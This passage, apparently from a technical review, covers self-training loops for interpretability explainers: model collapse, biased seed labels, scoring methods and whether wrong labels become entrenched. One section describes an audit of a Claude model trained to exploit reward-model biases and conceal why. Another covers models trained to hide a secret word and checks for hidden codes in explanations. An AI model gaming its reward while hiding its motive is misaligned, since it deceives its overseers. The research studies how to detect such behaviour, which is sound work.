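Labels can also become less varied because of how a model chooses its answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each is a nurse or a doctor. Two thirds of the training labels are "nurse". A classifier that always gives its most probable answer will label every new picture "nurse", and those labels enter the next training set. If it instead samples answers according to their predicted probabilities, it will choose "nurse" two thirds of the time, which preserves the original proportions.

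They proved a limit on this amplification. Suppose each round adds $m$ new labels from people and $k$ from the model, and training exaggerates the bias in its data by at most $\delta$. The total amplification then never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is $2\delta$ if people write half the new labels. It rises to $100\delta$ if they write 1%, and that will often be too large to guarantee anything. A finite limit requires new human labels in every round. If $m$ is zero, the limit is infinite, even if the original labels stay in the training set.

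In an experiment where half the photographs showed dogs and the model wrote 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Accuracy also improved because the dataset was growing.

The result was much worse in a task of describing people in photographs. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which about 70% of the people in the dataset were women. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model wrote 80% of the new labels and 95% when it wrote half. Most of the exaggeration therefore happened in the first round of training, and a large supply of human labels did not reverse it.

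Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model generated text by sampling randomly from the more probable words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search.

Training an explainer on its own top-ranked labels is riskier than training it on labels sampled from its outputs. Sampling preserves more variety, but it also preserves errors. If two thirds of the seed labels for a family of features are wrong, an explainer that reproduces them in proportion will be wrong two thirds of the time for those features.

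#### Chains of learners with the same expectations

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of learners who each learn a language from the one before. Each learner starts with a prior, or beliefs about which languages are likely, and updates it using examples from its predecessor. If each learner then picks a language at random according to its updated beliefs, the distribution of languages converges to the prior over many learners, regardless of which language the first one spoke.

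Suppose a chain of explainers passes on a description of the "shall" feature. Before seeing any evidence, each explainer gives "legal text" a probability of 80% and "the word 'shall'" 20%. The evidence it then receives from the previous explainer supports that explainer's label 75% of the time and the other label otherwise. The first explainer has the right label, "the word 'shall'". The second has it with probability 34%, the third with 22%, and the rest with about 20%. If the evidence supports the previous explainer's label 90% of the time, the probability declines more slowly but still falls to 20%.

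If each explainer instead chooses the more probable label, the right label disappears immediately in the 75% case, because "legal text" stays ahead, at 57% to 43%, even when the evidence favors "shall". Later work on such chains found that always picking the most probable option can amplify the prior instead of just reproducing it.

An explainer's prior comes largely from the language model it starts as, so training a fresh copy of that model in each round restores the same prior. Real explainers have some protection that this chain lacks, because they also receive the feature's vector. In experiments with people, what a chain converged to likewise depended on the things the language described as well as on the learners' expectations. Keeping the seed labels in the training set also gives every explainer a direct link to the start of the chain.

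### How rare features could get generic labels

Rare features can't vanish from an explainer's training set just because the explainer stops writing about them, since the features come from the sparse autoencoder. This is an advantage over a text generator trained on its own outputs. However, rare features can still lose their specific labels.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 features respond to legal text in general. Another 100 respond to narrower legal subjects, such as descriptions of property boundaries, and each has its own correct label. The explainer's training set contains "legal text" hundreds of times and each narrow label once. If each round replaces half the remaining narrow labels with "legal text", about 87 are gone after three rounds. Overall accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point, so a small improvement elsewhere would hide the loss.

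Keeping the seed labels would help here because their specific wording would still be in the training set, but only for the features that had seed labels. If a builder starts with 50,000 seed labels and the explainer adds a million of its own, the seed labels make up less than 5% of the total.

To show that this happens, researchers would need to follow the same features through at least three or four rounds. One version of the loop would train only on the latest labels, another would keep all earlier labels, and a control would train for equally long on the seed labels alone. Researchers would test each version on a gold set of features with known labels, kept out of training and divided into features with common labels and features with rare ones. If the collapse results carry over, accuracy on features with rare labels should fall fastest in the version trained only on the latest labels.

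A falling number of distinct labels wouldn't be enough evidence. An explainer that writes "contract clauses" every time, instead of alternating with "clauses in contracts", has lost nothing of value. Xie and Hu suggest watching whether frequent words become more probable, whether the variety of phrases falls and whether performance on rare cases worsens early. For an explainer, only the last of these requires known labels, and it is also the only one that directly measures a loss of accuracy. (Overlap between the labels of different features is a related measure, which belongs with scoring.)

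The explainer results described so far are compatible with labels growing generic over the rounds, but they don't measure this directly. The activation oracles' wrong answers were mostly generic, but the oracles had not trained on those answers. Natural language autoencoders got worse on two tests while their reward kept rising, but those tests did not compare rare and common features.

### When the original labels are wrong

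The advice to keep original data assumes that the data are correct, at least on average. But seed labels often come from another language model, so keeping them in the training set keeps the explainer's outputs close to that model's labels, including their systematic errors.

This difference is easy to miss because the collapse experiments often use machine-generated text as their "real" data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, and Mixtral generated the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used. A low error in these experiments means that a model still predicts the original stories well, which is a reasonable test of drift but not of whether a label is true.

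*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can avoid collapse even if it trains entirely on synthetic data, as long as everything it learns from can be traced back to stable sources. A fixed set of seed labels is stable even if a third of them are wrong.

A small calculation shows how much the seed labels' errors matter. Suppose the seed labels for one family of features share a systematic error of size $s$. In each round, a share $k$ of the training labels are seed labels, a share $g$ come from the previous explainer, and the rest are correct labels that people have checked. If the explainer averages what it learns, as in linear regression, its error $b_t$ after round $t$ follows

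$$b_{t+1} = k\,s + g\,b_t$$

The first explainer learns only from seed labels, so it starts with the full error.

| Seed labels | Explainer's own labels | Checked labels | Error left after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 45% | 50% | 5% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |

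If the training set contains only seed labels and the explainer's own labels, the error never changes, whatever their proportions. Adding a few checked labels reduces the error slightly, but the seed labels then keep it from falling further. In the long run, the remaining error depends only on the share of labels from outside the loop that are wrong, which is nine tenths in the second row and half in the third.

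Dropping the seed labels, as in the last row, eventually removes nearly all of the systematic error, but scattered error builds up more. A formula from Dohmatob and colleagues, for a loop that gets fresh correct data each round, gives a build-up of about ten times one round's error when 95% of the labels come from the previous model, and 1.3 times when 50% do. The setup in the last row would also leave rare features with very little protection.

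Real explainers don't just average their labels. An explainer that learns the most common label in each cluster would ignore the 5% of labels that were checked. Spreading a small number of checked labels evenly over all features is therefore likely to achieve little.

Human checks are better used to correct the seed set. If a person finds that the label "legal text" is wrong for a feature that responds to "shall", the builder can check neighboring features and correct or remove every seed label with the same problem. The remaining seed labels can stay in the training set to limit drift. A scorer that runs the target model can also filter the explainer's new labels, but the seed labels should go through the same filter, because coming first doesn't make them more reliable.

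Keeping the original labels requires a record of who or what wrote each label, and in which round, because after a few rounds a seed label and the explainer's copies of it look identical. Without that record, a builder who corrects the original "legal text" labels could leave thousands of copies in the training set, and the next explainer would learn the mistake again.

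## Scoring explanations by running the target model

A scorer that runs the target model can check a label against the model's activations, which, unlike votes and confidence, don't come from the explainer. Whether the activations expose a wrong label depends on which texts the scorer runs and how it turns the activations into a score.

### Simulation, detection and generation

Simulation scoring correlates a feature's real activations with those a language model predicts from the label. Detection scoring usually gives the share of passages that a model correctly sorts into active and inactive using the label. Generation scoring gives the share of newly written passages that activate the feature.

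These tests can rank the same labels differently. Suppose the feature for "shall" is tested on 20 passages of 20 tokens each. Ten contain "shall" once: two come from leases, five from other legal documents and three from ordinary conversation. The other ten don't contain "shall" and are unrelated to law. Suppose also that half the passages a model writes to match "legal text" contain "shall", and that a simulator given that label predicts equal activation on every token of a legal passage.

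| Label | Simulation | Detection | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'shall'" | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| "Legal text" (too broad) | 0.12 | 85% | 50% |
| "The word 'shall' in leases" (too narrow) | 0.44 | 60% | 100% |

Detection scores the broad label higher than the narrow one, while simulation and generation score the narrow one higher. Generation also can't distinguish the narrow label from the right one, because passages written about leases won't include sentences like "Shall we dance?"

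The choice of inactive passages matters just as much. If all ten were court rulings without "shall", the broad label's detection score would fall from 85% to 35%, while the narrow label's would stay at 60%. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 passages per feature, ten of them drawn at random. Few of those ten will be near misses. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on about 71% of the passages. Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength, which makes it much harder for a label that describes only the strongest cases to score well. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in these scores.

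Detection is popular mainly because it is cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated that even the cheaper form of simulation costs about six times as much. Scores from the two methods correlated about equally well with human ratings of 81 labels (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60).

### How SAEExplainer uses activations as a reward

SAEExplainer, the explainer that He and colleagues trained, learns from a version of generation scoring. They built one for each of two layers in three target models, as follows:

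1. Train the explainer to imitate between 10,000 and 40,000 Neuronpedia labels.
2. Have it write six candidate labels for each of 5,000 or 10,000 new features.
3. Have another language model write four short texts to match each candidate.
4. Run the texts through the target model and score each candidate by the highest activation that any of its four texts reaches.
5. Pair the highest-scoring candidate with one that scored lower, and train the explainer to prefer the winner.
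6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the improved explainer.

In symbols, if $T_e$ is the set of texts written for candidate $e$ and $a_t$ is the feature's peak activation on text $t$, the score is

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t$$

The losing label is normally the best of those that scored at least 15% below the winner. This gives the explainer a plausible but weaker label to learn from instead of an obviously bad one.

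The training method in step 5 is direct preference optimization. For a winning label $w$ and a losing label $l$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the explainer now gives a label, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave at the start of the round, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages large changes. The loss falls when the winner gains probability relative to the loser. Only the two labels in the pair appear in the formula, so a correct label that the explainer never wrote has no direct influence.

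### What two rounds achieved

He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new features per layer. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of ten newly written texts that reach at least half the feature's highest recorded activation. They also tested the seed labels and labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

| Target model and layer | Seed labels | Claude labels | GPT-5 labels | SAEExplainer |
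|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama 8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 35.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

The explainer clearly outscored its seed labels. Its lead over the best labels from larger models is smaller, at three to nine points. For layer 15 of Llama, its lead over GPT-5 is 5.9 points in a significance test, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 9.7. But that test uses a GPT-5 score of 52.5%, while the main results give 54.5% for the same layer, which would reduce the lead to about four points.

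SAEExplainer lost a few comparisons on other measures. In one test, a label passes if texts written to match it activate the feature more, on average, than unrelated texts do. On layer 31 of Gemma 9B, 84.3% of SAEExplainer's labels passed, compared with 86.3% of both Claude's and GPT-5's. Another test amplifies the feature, and a judge picks which of three sets of resulting texts fits the label. On layer 22 of Gemma 27B, the judge chose correctly 38.3% of the time with SAEExplainer's labels, 39.3% with Claude's and 40.0% with GPT-5's, where guessing would give 33%. With 300 features, gaps of one or two points could easily be chance, as could some of SAEExplainer's narrowest wins.

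The first round produced most of the reported gain on layer 15 of Llama. It raised generative accuracy by 26%. The share of labels that beat unrelated texts rose by 20.3 points, and the share that passed the amplification test rose by 5 points. The second round improved all three again. After imitation alone, the explainer labeled one feature as HTML tags and their attributes, and after round one as the opening tag for a table footnote. Neither label produced any text that activated the feature. After round two, the explainer wrote that the feature responds to superscript tags, and all ten texts generated from that label activated it.

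#### Less overlap between labels

Training also made the labels more distinct. He and colleagues took 2,000 features and picked out the 10% of pairs with the least similar vectors. They then measured what share of those pairs had labels among the 10% most similar in meaning. The share was 15.92% for the seed labels, 6.66% for Claude's and 3.74% for SAEExplainer's.

If labels were unrelated to vectors, the expected figure would be 10%. The seed labels did worse than that, probably because GPT-4o-mini gave broad labels such as "technical terms" to features that have little in common. This loop therefore made labels less generic, whereas one might expect the opposite from research on model collapse.

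The fall to 3.74% isn't direct evidence of accuracy, however. SAEExplainer takes the vectors as input, so it will tend to give very different vectors different labels, whether or not the labels are right. An explainer that labeled every vector in one region "law" and every vector in another "cooking" would do well on this measure even if the correct labels were the reverse.

#### A test with human readers

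The best evidence that the labels improved comes from three people who each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a label and two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all, and guessed which one activated it. They averaged 31.0 right out of 50 with the seed labels, 37.3 with GPT-5's, 40.7 with Claude's and 43.7 with SAEExplainer's, compared with 25 expected from guessing. A label as broad as "legal text" should do badly when both texts are legal. The test covers only strong activations, though, so a label that is too narrow could still pass.

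### Mistakes this score may leave in place

He and colleagues did not measure which kinds of wrong label survive their training. The weaknesses below follow from how the score works, and the examples use invented numbers. Only an experiment could show how common these weaknesses are.

#### Features with no good candidate

A feature enters a round of preference training only if at least one of its six candidate explanations reaches a minimum activation score. The six scores must also differ by at least 10% of the highest, so a feature drops out if all its candidates score about the same.

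Dropping a feature when all six candidate labels fail makes sense as quality control, since the failures don't identify the right label. But it removes the features the explainer is worst at labeling. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of six will be right 74% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, that happens only 6% of the time. A family of features that the explainer almost always mislabels will therefore contribute few corrections to training, and the explainer will still be labeling those features afterward.

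What it learns from other features may still help, just as majority voting on some math problems corrected the answers to others. He and colleagues also reused the same features in round two for five of the six layers, so features that had dropped out could be included again.

#### Labels that are partly right

Taking the maximum means that only one of the four texts has to succeed. Suppose the feature for "shall" has an activation of 10 whenever the word appears and 0 otherwise.

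| Label | Texts that contain "shall" | Average activation | Expected maximum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'shall'" | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| "Legal text" | 50% | 5 | 9.4 |
| "The word 'shall' and names of rivers" | 50% | 5 | 9.4 |
| "Names of rivers" | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Taking the maximum gives the half-right labels nearly the same score as the right one, so adding "rivers" to a good label barely lowers its score. An average would give the half-right labels half the score.

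The correct label can even score lower than the wrong one. The feature's strongest activations come from statutes and contracts, so suppose "shall" produces an activation of 10 in legal prose and 6 in conversation. If the model writes everyday sentences for the label "the word 'shall'", that label scores 6, while "legal text" has a 94% chance of scoring 10. When it does, the explainer trains on a pair that ranks "legal text" above the correct label. This would be entrenchment in the full sense, because the score rises as the mistake becomes more common.

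An example from He and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell which part of a label a feature responds to. Their explainer described the feature for "Hates" as film titles containing that word, often provocative or humorous ones. The matching text listed three such titles and reached an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest on record. They take this as confirmation of the label. But the text combined the word, the film titles and the humor, so it can't show whether the feature would be just as active on "she hates Paris" in an ordinary letter, which they could have checked by running the model on that sentence.

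They did find some evidence that the score narrows what the labels capture. When they trained on one layer with two, six and ten candidates per feature, generative accuracy rose with the number of candidates, but performance on the amplification test fell. They suggest that with more candidates, training can favor labels with higher peak activations at the expense of the feature's broader meaning, and they call this a fundamental trade-off.

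#### A test that resembles the reward

Generative accuracy is close to the objective the explainer was trained to maximize. In both cases, a language model writes texts of 15 to 30 words from the label alone, and the target model's peak activation decides the result. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing to keep the explainer from exploiting one wording. The test also counts successes among ten texts instead of taking a maximum. A label that consistently describes only the strongest cases would still pass.

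The improvement over the seed labels was 10 to 27 points on generative accuracy and 4 to 15 points on the amplification test, which is less similar to the reward. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a smaller gain on the amplification test is what we would expect if some of the gain is specific to the reward. None of the automated tests checked the labels against a broad sample of naturally occurring text. A detection test using passages from the whole range of activation strengths, with near misses among the inactive ones, would show whether the labels had become too narrow.

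Two rounds are also too few to show a trend. Theory suggests that a loop with an imperfect scorer can improve at first and get worse later.

### Where repeated filtering leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied loops in which a model generates data, a verifier discards some of it, and the model retrains on the rest. In the paper's linear regression problem, the verifier has its own estimate of the true rule and accepts any data point close enough to that estimate's prediction. The verifier's bias is the distance between its estimate and the true rule.

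Filtering reduces random error but pulls the model toward the verifier's estimate. For one coefficient, leaving out some smaller terms, the squared error changes in a single round from

$$\frac{1}{N} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{a^2}{N} + \frac{a}{n} + b^2$$

measured in units of the noise variance. Here $N$ reflects how much real data the first model had, $n$ is the number of synthetic examples that passed the filter, $a$ is a number below 1 that shrinks as filtering removes more random error, and $b$ is the pull from the verifier's bias.

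With $N = 100$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $a = 0.5$, the error starts at 0.010. It falls to 0.003 with an unbiased verifier and to 0.0055 with $b = 0.05$. With $b = 0.1$ it rises to 0.013, and more synthetic data can't bring it below 0.0125. Retraining helps when the first model is noisy and the verifier is only slightly biased.

Yi and colleagues proved that over many rounds, as the amount of accepted data grows, the model converges to the verifier's estimate wherever it started. A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate. The model converges to the truth if the verifier is unbiased.

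Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and each round halves the model's distance from that estimate. Without random noise, the model's distance from the true value changes as follows.

| Starting value | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

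The poor model reaches the correct answer, then moves past it toward the verifier's mistake. Someone who stopped after two rounds would see only improvement. The better model improves in the first round but ends with twice its initial error.

Yi and colleagues saw early gains and a later plateau in real generators too. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a second network rated most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. When the second network was trained on fewer real digits, progress stopped early or reversed. Without a filter, image quality got much worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds and then leveled off. Its filter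 compared each summary with a human-written one, but feature explainers have no such reference.

An explainer differs from these models in that it trains on preferences instead of filtered examples, and its labels aren't points on a line. Yi and colleagues mention related work on selection by reward, where the model loses variety and ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs. That setting is probably closer to SAEExplainer.

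Running the target model gives its true activations, so any bias comes from the scoring rule. If the rule gives full marks to both "the word 'shall'" and "the word 'shall' in leases", more rounds give the explainer no reason to choose the broader, correct label. If it gives higher marks to "legal text", more rounds should make that label more common. We can't tell from the theory whether two rounds of SAEExplainer fall before or after the turning point. Continuing to round five or ten and running the human test after each round would help answer this.

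### High scores on untrained networks

A label can also score well on a feature that has little to do with anything the target model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia language models and on copies with randomized weights. They had Llama 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. Fuzzing is similar to detection, but the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

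For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one quite well. In a control that fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, scores fell to near chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of pattern, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

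This is probably because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active only on one word, such as "nature" or "file", and any judge can apply a correct label like "the word 'file'". Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were active on fewer distinct tokens, while features from the trained model became less tied to single tokens in later layers. They claim only that a high average score is weak evidence of learned concepts, not that autoencoders fail on trained models.

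Researchers who replied mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance. According to a summary in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* on the forum LessWrong, they considered the findings valid but partly due to the labeling pipeline. *SAEBench* notes a related weakness, which is that it has been difficult to show statistically significant differences between sparse autoencoder designs using automated scores of this kind.

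In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In the mildest version, each feature's direction could move until its cosine with its random starting direction fell to 0.8, so it could still gain a component of up to 0.6 along a learned direction.

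The labels may still be correct, including "the word 'file'". The concern in training an explainer is that single-word features are the easiest to activate with a short text, so they are the most likely to survive filtering and supply training pairs. The average score could rise because the explainer got better at labeling these features, while its labels for more abstract features stayed wrong. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomized models. A builder could run the whole training loop on a randomized model and see how much of the improvement also appears there.

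### Revising labels without retraining

The same evidence can correct labels one at a time, without training anything. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 in several roles to explain a feature. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate the feature most and proposes four explanations. It writes a text to test each one, sees the activations, and then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation or tries another test. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations into one label, which may list several unrelated triggers.

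Neuronpedia labeled one Qwen3-4B feature as negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and neither activated the feature. SAGE's final label described a detector for the ending of "can't". Generation scoring alone might have left the original label in place, since some texts full of negative contractions will contain "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia-style labels that GPT-5 wrote from the same passages. Averaged over 12 layers in three models, SAGE's generative accuracy was 59%, compared with 30% for the labels, and its simulation score was 0.71, compared with 0.64. On one layer the simulation scores tied. As with SAEExplainer, the gain was larger on the measure that most resembles the method's own feedback, which for SAGE is generative accuracy. Han and colleagues tested only ten features per layer, so the results for single layers are rough.

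*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar system that tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. The matched negative texts are a good idea. The system ranks the original label against up to four revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates don't show that the revisions were better on average, because a revision would come first 80% of the time if the original and four revisions were all equally good. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won more often than any single round of revisions did.

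An agent that mislabels one feature doesn't become more likely to make the same mistake on the next, because its weights never change. It can still repeat the tendencies of its underlying language model. The main drawback is the compute agents need. SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn, while a trained explainer writes a label in a single pass. A builder could therefore use agents to correct seed labels in feature families that look suspicious and leave the other features to the explainer.

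SAGE keeps competing explanations and tests them against each other, which is its most useful feature for a training loop. Unrelated negative texts don't help with "shall", because a text such as a recipe should be inactive under both "legal text" and "the word 'shall'". The two labels give opposite predictions for a court ruling without "shall" and for the question "Shall we dance?", so those texts can separate them. A scorer could use such texts whenever a feature's candidate explanations disagree, which would take a few more runs of the target model. If all six candidates are versions of "legal text", the competing explanation has to come from another source, such as a different explainer or a person.

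## Scoring explanations by rebuilding the activation

A scorer that runs the target model on test texts can only catch mistakes those texts expose. Natural language autoencoders don't need test texts. They explain a whole activation instead of a single feature. The score depends on how well a second model can rebuild that activation from the explanation, but a false explanation can still score well.

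### How the two models train together

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeat the following steps throughout training:

1. Run a text through the target model and record the activation $h$ at one token, scaled to length 1.
2. Insert $h$ into the explainer's prompt in place of a word. The explainer (which they call the verbalizer) writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. Give only this explanation to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. The reconstructor outputs a rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$.
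4. Compute the squared error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$, which adds up the squared differences between the two lists of numbers.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and make the explainer more likely to write explanations that lead to small errors.

For the open models, step 5 compares several explanations of the same activation and favors the ones that the reconstructor used best.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

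$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and a lease produced (1, 0) and a recipe (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing it gives a squared error of 0.5 for each text. If the reconstructor turns the explanation "legal text" into (0.8, 0.4) and "recipe" into (0.3, 0.9), its squared errors are 0.20 and 0.10. They average 0.15, so the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.70.

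Suppose the explainer always writes "recipe" for the lease and "legal text" for the recipe. A reconstructor trained on these explanations learns the swapped meanings and outputs the same numbers as before, so the score is still 0.70. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a successful reconstruction proves only that the text identifies the activation, which it can do without describing it correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

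### Starting from Claude's guesses

Explanations are readable mainly because of how training starts. An untrained copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a word, and it responds with nonsense. In some early runs that started from such a copy, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even as the fraction of variance explained increased.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 a text and ask which four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about". They then train the explainer to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer. Claude is given only the text, not the activation, so these seed explanations are guesses. The researchers write that their prompt "deliberately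 leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

The warm start typically brings the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4, and the joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

During joint training, a penalty discourages the explainer from drifting away from its warm start. In simplified form, the explainer maximizes

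$$-\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $D$ measures how far its current probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the warm-start probabilities $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If training balanced the two terms perfectly, the probability of an explanation $z$ with reward $r(z)$ would be proportional to

$$\pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

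Suppose the warm start leaves the explainer writing "a contract" 99% of the time and "the word 'shall'" 1% of the time. The second explanation then needs a reward advantage of $\beta \ln 99$, or about $4.6\beta$, to become as likely as the first. A large $\beta$ keeps the text readable, but it also makes any mistakes in Claude's guesses harder to train away.

### Finding a planted objective

These explanations can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models (the models that grade a chatbot's answers during training). One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why it did so.

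An AI agent then investigated the model and won if it found the common cause, that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could read the explanations won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents that couldn't read the explanations won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias.

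The autoencoder was trained only on generic text that didn't mention the fictional paper. But its explainer began as a copy of the model under investigation and inherited that model's knowledge of the paper, so it might have recalled the paper instead of reading it from the activation. Recall alone doesn't easily explain why the results depended on the layer, though. Explainers trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and earlier research had also failed to find reward-model features there.

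The explanations helped agents find the cause but did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviors. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often found the fictional paper almost immediately, and the explanations gave them no advantage.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence that training on reconstruction can make explanations more accurate about at least some facts. An explainer described how the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word differed from those of the original model. Its descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. After further reinforcement learning on such differences, the explainer revealed the word more often, including for models it hadn't trained on.

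### Which claims tend to be false

A confabulation is a false claim that reads like a sensible explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims about the input text from each explanation and judge whether they were true. In the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku judged about 64% of claims about themes to be true, compared with 28% of claims naming a person, place or work and 24% of claims about other details. For example, the explanation of a text on Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

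The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout joint training, while the writing got steadily worse. The researchers take the flat rate as a sign that reconstruction doesn't directly encourage confabulation. But the claims also didn't become more reliable, even though the loop's score increased greatly.

They found two signs that a claim is true. The first is repetition. When they ran the explainer on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Like a majority vote, this check can fail when the same mistake is repeated. For example, an explainer that has learned to associate "shall" with contracts may write "contract" at every token of "Shall we dance?"

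The second sign is that deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Deleting a false but relevant claim also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were noisy in individual explanations, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on single claims. It is also unclear why further training didn't reduce the false claims, since the true ones were more useful for reconstruction.

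The researchers also looked for hidden codes. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, so any code that depended on exact wording or order was weak. These tests can't detect the kind of swap in the two-number example, because "recipe" would still be false after translation.

### Starting from false explanations

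The most direct test of entrenchment is a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, in which two researchers changed the explanations Claude wrote for the warm start and measured how much of each change survived joint training. They used the released training code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their normal run explained 0.70 of the variance, compared with 0.75 for the original.

In the first version, each of Claude's explanations ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the explainer reliably added this sentence to its own explanations. It stopped completely within the first 100 of about 780 joint training steps.

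In the second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the explanations themselves, for example by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. Only 9% of the explainer's outputs mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% did after 200. At the end, two out of 1,000 did, one of them referring to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for the city.

The researchers attribute this to the explainer's limit of 150 tokens, since text about Carthage used some of them without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. Scoring by reconstruction has an advantage here over imitation, which preserves whatever all the seed labels have in common. The advantage is limited, though, because the bold headings in Claude's summaries remained after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training.

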